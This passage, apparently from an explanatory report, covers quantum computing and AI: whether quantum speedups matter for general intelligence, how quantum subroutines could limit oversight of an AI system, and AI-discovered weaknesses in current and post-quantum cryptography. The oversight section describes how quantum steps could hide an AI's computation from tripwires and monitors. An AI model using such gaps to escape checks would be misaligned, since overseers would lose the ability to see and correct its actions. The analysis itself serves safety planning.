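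Grabowska and Gunia have better arguments against a large speedup. They accept that quantum computers can be exponentially faster on special problems, but see no evidence that general intelligence depends on those problems. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, researchers have found quadratic speedups for choosing actions. The system must still wait for the result of each action, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. People are also no better than ordinary computers at tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring. Sevilla makes a similar point about the brain, which doesn't seem to use quantum speedups but is generally intelligent.

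In 2024, Grabowska and Gunia saw no evidence that existing AI methods were close to general intelligence. METR's 2026 findings on automated research make that view harder to defend. They also strengthen the case that superintelligence wouldn't need quantum computers, since all the progress METR found was made on ordinary chips.

A different argument holds that human consciousness depends on quantum effects, so only a quantum computer could reproduce or extend it. Neven co-wrote one such proposal, which suggests that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a superposition forms. He and Spiropulu cite unpublished signs that isotopes of xenon differ in strength as anesthetics, and suggest eventually linking a brain to a quantum computer as a test. Grabowska and Gunia report the usual objection that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. Even if Neven were right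 about consciousness, an AI might not need it to outperform people.

### Overseeing an AI that uses a quantum computer

An AI system with quantum subroutines would probably be an ordinary neural network that sends certain problems to a quantum computer. People could record the problem, the circuit and the answer, but they couldn't watch the calculation without changing it.

For example, a qubit that starts at 0 returns to 0 after two Hadamard gates because of interference. If an overseer measures the qubit between the gates, the result is random and the superposition disappears. The second gate then creates a new superposition, so the final answer is random too. The overseer has learned almost nothing and has ruined the calculation. Saving a copy to inspect later doesn't work either, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

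In an ordinary neural network, researchers can record every intermediate number and rerun the calculation, although they often can't interpret the numbers. With a quantum subroutine, they can rerun the circuit and stop it at different points, but each run reveals only a few bits. Fully describing a large quantum state would take exponentially many runs. They can also test small versions of the circuit on ordinary computers.

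Some of a quantum computer's answers are easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, but the lowest energy of a complicated molecule is much harder to confirm. Even classical results can look reliable when they are wrong. Using a different method, Koh and colleagues found that a published energy for part of an enzyme was off by about 20 times chemists' usual tolerance, even though such a calculation can pass the standard convergence test. Cryptographers have designed ways for an ordinary computer to test a quantum computer's answers, but these greatly increase the computation required.

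Sevilla and Pablo Moreno argued in 2019 that all this changes little for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their reasons were that quantum computing mainly provides faster computation, and that the difficulty of measuring quantum states doesn't undermine any major assumption of alignment research. They listed four possible exceptions:

- Tripwires are alarms that go off when an AI system does something forbidden. An alarm that monitored a quantum state would disturb it.
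- Adversarial blinding keeps particular information from an AI system. Checking that it has worked may require looking at the system's internal state.
- Informed oversight gives the overseer access to how the system reached its answer, which a quantum step would partly hide.
- Work on side effects tries to stop an AI system from causing unintended changes while it pursues its goal.

One reader replied that knowing about quantum computing could still help researchers prioritize safety work if quantum computing affected which kinds of AI succeed. Sevilla thought this would be worth pursuing only if quantum computers were likely to arrive before transformative AI and become a core part of it. Neither condition looks likely for a superhuman AI researcher, which will probably arrive years before a large quantum computer.

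The argument still looks sound for AI systems that only occasionally use a quantum computer. The worst case would be a system that did most of its computation inside one, where nobody could follow it. That is impractical for any model like today's, because a quantum computer would take weeks to process a single word. A more realistic danger is that an AI system relies on an unchecked, incorrect simulation result, for example when choosing a material to manufacture.

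In his later analysis, Sevilla still advises against pursuing a career in quantum computing as a way to help with alignment. But he warns that if more computing power leads developers to build AI systems that are harder to understand, quantum computers could make this problem worse. Researchers would also have to revisit the question if quantum computers became central to advanced AI. He also suggests that an overseer with a quantum computer might be able to check an AI system that doesn't have one. Quantum hardware should be fairly easy to track and regulate, because it needs extreme physical conditions and a few large companies will probably run most of it.

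## What happens to encryption when AI and quantum computers both threaten it?

AI has already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, probably years before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives. Either technology alone could break some of today's public-key encryption, and the two combined could also threaten the post-quantum encryption designed to replace it. In November 2026 an AI system found a new attack on the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Only a large quantum computer could run the attack, and it is far too slow to break the standards, so switching to them is still the best defense against both technologies.

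### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a faulty program won't remove them. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

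The two companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Governments responded before the companies made their statement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch immediately.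 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the discovery from its US partner and confirmed on December 3 that it is new and valid. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. Its advice differs less from the NSA's than it seems to, because the NSA was mainly addressing operators of classified and military networks.

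The NSA's guidance gives some clues about what the AI companies found. The agency tells operators to remove several methods that the government hasn't approved for its own use, and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without a machine to run it. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reaches a similar conclusion about elliptic curves and suspects that AI has made no progress on factoring.

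Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, warned more broadly that people should assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials have confirmed neither reading. The NSA hasn't said that anyone has broken the methods it wants removed, and Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involves quantum computers.

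Outsiders can't check this result because it is secret, but there are good reasons to believe it. Two competing companies each found weaknesses, the NCSC vouches for the discovery, and both companies are replacing their own encryption early. The secrecy may not last, since another researcher matched Google's secret elliptic-curve circuits within about two months.

### RSA-896 and the distance to RSA-2048

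In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits.

RSA-2048 is still far out of reach for ordinary computers because the work grows so quickly with the size of the number. The standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known classical method, puts the work for factoring N in proportion to

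exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, but RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896. If the chips that factored RSA-896 had needed one week, they would need about 670 million years for RSA-2048. Even if the world's factoring capacity doubled every year, it would take 35 years before RSA-2048 could be factored in a week.

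AI can write faster software for the known factoring method, but a hundredfold improvement would still leave RSA-2048 about 350 million times harder to factor than RSA-896 was. Breaking it would take either a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm or a fundamentally better classical method. A better classical method is possible, since AI has recently found better methods for other problems that experts thought were hard, including 3-SAT. However, the factoring record is not evidence that one is coming.

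### Lattice problems and the new standards

Post-quantum cryptography needs mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm can't solve. Two of NIST's first three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattice problems. ML-KEM lets people agree on secret keys. ML-DSA lets them make digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check, so a signature can prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

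A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions it looks like the crossings on a sheet of graph paper, and anyone can see which crossing is closest to a given spot. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) explains that grids with hundreds of dimensions are easy to navigate with a secret key but very hard without one.

The standards turn this into a problem of solving equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Then 4x + 7y leaves 13, and 9x + 2y leaves 3. The owner of the secret adds a small error to each result and publishes 14 and 2. An attacker who solves the equations as if these results were exact gets the wrong secret, x = 5 and y = 4.

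With a few more equations, she could solve this toy case by trying all 289 possible pairs. But ML-KEM has at least 512 unknowns, and the errors grow as she combines equations to eliminate unknowns. The possible error-free results form a lattice, and the published results are a point close to it, so finding the secret means finding the nearest lattice point.

If every equation had its own random coefficients, the keys would be very large. The standards avoid this by using structured lattices, in which each block of 256 equations reuses the same 256 coefficients in shifted order, with some signs changed. A block then needs only 256 numbers instead of 65,536. But an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

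### An attack found by AI that needs a quantum computer

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that does exploit it. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps at n = 256. Doubling n would raise this to 512⁹, or 2⁸¹. The same doubling would raise an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps from 2²⁵⁶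 to 2⁵¹².

The real algorithm is much slower than this illustration at practical sizes. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, under assumptions that favor the attacker. Guessing the 256-bit secret that ML-KEM protects would be quicker, since it takes at most 2²⁵⁶ tries. The attack is also limited because its advantage comes from increasing n, while the stronger versions of the standards keep n at 256 and add more blocks.

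A practical attack of this kind would therefore need a much better algorithm as well as a large quantum computer. A far smaller quantum computer would break today's public-key encryption, so CIRG recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that the result doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organizations to keep to their existing timetables.

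The result still weakens the long-term case for structured lattices. Anthropic says it has less long-term confidence in them, and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. Improvements will matter if they reduce the computing resources the attack needs at the sizes people use.

Anthropic also reported finding no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which don't have the repeating pattern. Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they found. That reassurance may not last, because later models could find better attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used an earlier model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also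 improved an attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes. Researchers are still choosing and testing the new systems, so they can reject a weak one before the world depends on it. His optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

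CIRG recommends preparing for surprises by combining two schemes that use different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Many websites already combine ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, that combination is hardly stronger than ML-KEM alone. CIRG therefore also wants NIST to standardize more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

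### Mosca's inequality with two threats

Mosca's rule for setting deadlines is an inequality. If x is the years of secrecy the data needs, y the years the switch takes and z the years until someone can break the old encryption, some recorded data is at risk when

x + y > z

Suppose a company's designs must stay secret for 10 years, switching to post-quantum encryption takes 5 years, and a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives in 14 years. The secrecy period and the switch add up to 15 years, so designs sent in the last year of the switch are at risk. Finishing the switch a year sooner would remove that risk.

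If AI finds a practical attack after six years, everything the company sends during the switch is at risk, along with anything an attacker recorded in the four years before the switch began. A faster switch would reduce the damage, but it couldn't protect the earlier recordings.

When either of two threats could break encryption, z is the earlier of their two dates, because an attacker needs only one working method. An attack like Anthropic's on lattices needs both the algorithm and a quantum computer, so it becomes possible only at the later date.

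The dates are uncertain, so it helps to put the inequality in terms of probability. The latest expert survey implies a yearly rate of about 0.049 for a CRQC. Suppose, as a purely invented figure, that the rate for a practical attack found by AI is 0.03. If the two are independent, the rates add up, and the chance that some data is at risk is

1 − e^(−0.079(x + y))

The table assumes that the switch takes five years.

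| Years the data must stay secret | Quantum threat alone | Quantum and AI threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | 52% | 69% |
| 30 | 82% | 94% |

The AI threat makes the largest proportional difference in the first row, to systems that only have to be secure while in use, mainly digital signatures. A forged signature is useful only while someone still trusts the old system, so an attacker gains nothing by storing signatures today. Organizations could therefore replace encryption first and signatures later. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the most important US government systems have until 2030 to replace their key exchange and until 2031 to replace their signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. After the NSA's warning, Valsorda began treating this kind of protection as something to do now rather than later.

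An attack discovered by AI would also come with less warning than a quantum one. Building a large quantum computer takes years of visible progress in qubits and error rates, even if the final machine is secret. A mathematical attack can appear without such signs and may run on computers that attackers already own. The chance of a discovery probably jumps when a stronger model appears, so the formula's constant rate fits AI poorly. For some systems, z may already be close to zero.

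The most useful response is to make y smaller. In *Cryptographic agility*, the NCSC (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that plans need to keep pace. Operators of an agile system can replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. If agility cut the switch from five years to one, the 33% in the table would fall to about 8%.

### Recorded traffic

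"Harvest now, decrypt later" works because most secure connections use two kinds of cryptography. When a browser connects to a website, the two use a public-key method to agree on a temporary key, then use that key to encrypt the rest of the connection with a cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper can store all of this traffic. If she later breaks the public-key step, she gets the temporary key and can read the connection without attacking AES.

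The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later with a quantum computer. Switching to post-quantum cryptography protects only what people send afterward, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy an adversary already has.

This is a serious risk for governments but a minor one for most people. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't mind if someone reads his shopping history in 75 years. The amount of vulnerable traffic is also shrinking. Whitehouse estimates that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption.

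Attackers with early quantum computers would also have to choose their targets. Google estimates that breaking one elliptic-curve key would take about 20 minutes. At that rate, one machine could break around 26,000 keys a year, and a large website makes far more connections than that every day. A practical attack that runs on ordinary computers could be worse, because an attacker could use many machines at once.

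AI could then make the decrypted material more useful. Reading a billion messages at one minute each would take one person more than 8,000 working years. An AI system could search them for names, passwords or military plans in much less time, so an adversary has more reason to store traffic even when there is too much for people to read.

### What AI companies have to protect

The weights of a leading AI model are among the most valuable files a company owns. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

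Recording encrypted weights to decrypt later is probably a poor plan, because models go out of date quickly. If weights stay valuable for two years and the company switches its encryption within one, the chance of a successful attack in time from quantum computers alone is about 14%, using the same rate as before. By then, the thief might have a model no better than one available for free.

An attack that works immediately would be much more serious, because someone who could forge signatures might pose as a trusted server or get a company's computers to accept malicious software, and then copy the company's current AI model. Thieves also have easier options, such as stealing passwords or bribing employees, so better encryption would remove only part of the danger.

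Someone who stole a model that can find cryptographic weaknesses could use it to rediscover the attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models, and this risk is a good reason to do so.

Users' conversations with AI systems need protection for longer than the models do, because people discuss illnesses, legal disputes and business plans, and some of those details could still cause harm decades later. That makes "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks a concern, and the companies' decision to switch by mid-2027 should help more with conversations than with the weights.

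### Separate policies for one problem

US policy has mostly dealt with the two technologies separately. The June executive order sets deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. The AI restrictions under discussion would control who can use AI to look for weaknesses.

The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It might also require companies to show it any significant findings first and limit what their customers can do. The sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,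 2026).

The case for restrictions is that a practical attack could do enormous damage if it became public before people had replaced vulnerable systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. But a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. CIRG wants AI companies to share more, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them.

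The best policy may depend on which systems researchers study. Governments have already decided to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so publishing new attacks on them would help attackers more than defenders. Research on their replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, is much more valuable, because people need to know about any weakness before they finish switching. A general pause would stop both kinds of research.

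Giving the NSA the first look at new findings would create a conflict of interest, since part of its job is to break other countries' codes. It could have a reason to keep a weakness secret. In this case, it publicly urged people to replace the vulnerable systems but didn't say what was wrong with them.

NIST has started to plan for both technologies together. In its December 3 statement, NIST (2026) cites rapid advances in AI and quantum computing as reasons to speed up the switch, starting with high-risk systems. It also calls on cryptographers to urgently reconsider their projections because AI tools for analyzing cryptography are improving quickly.
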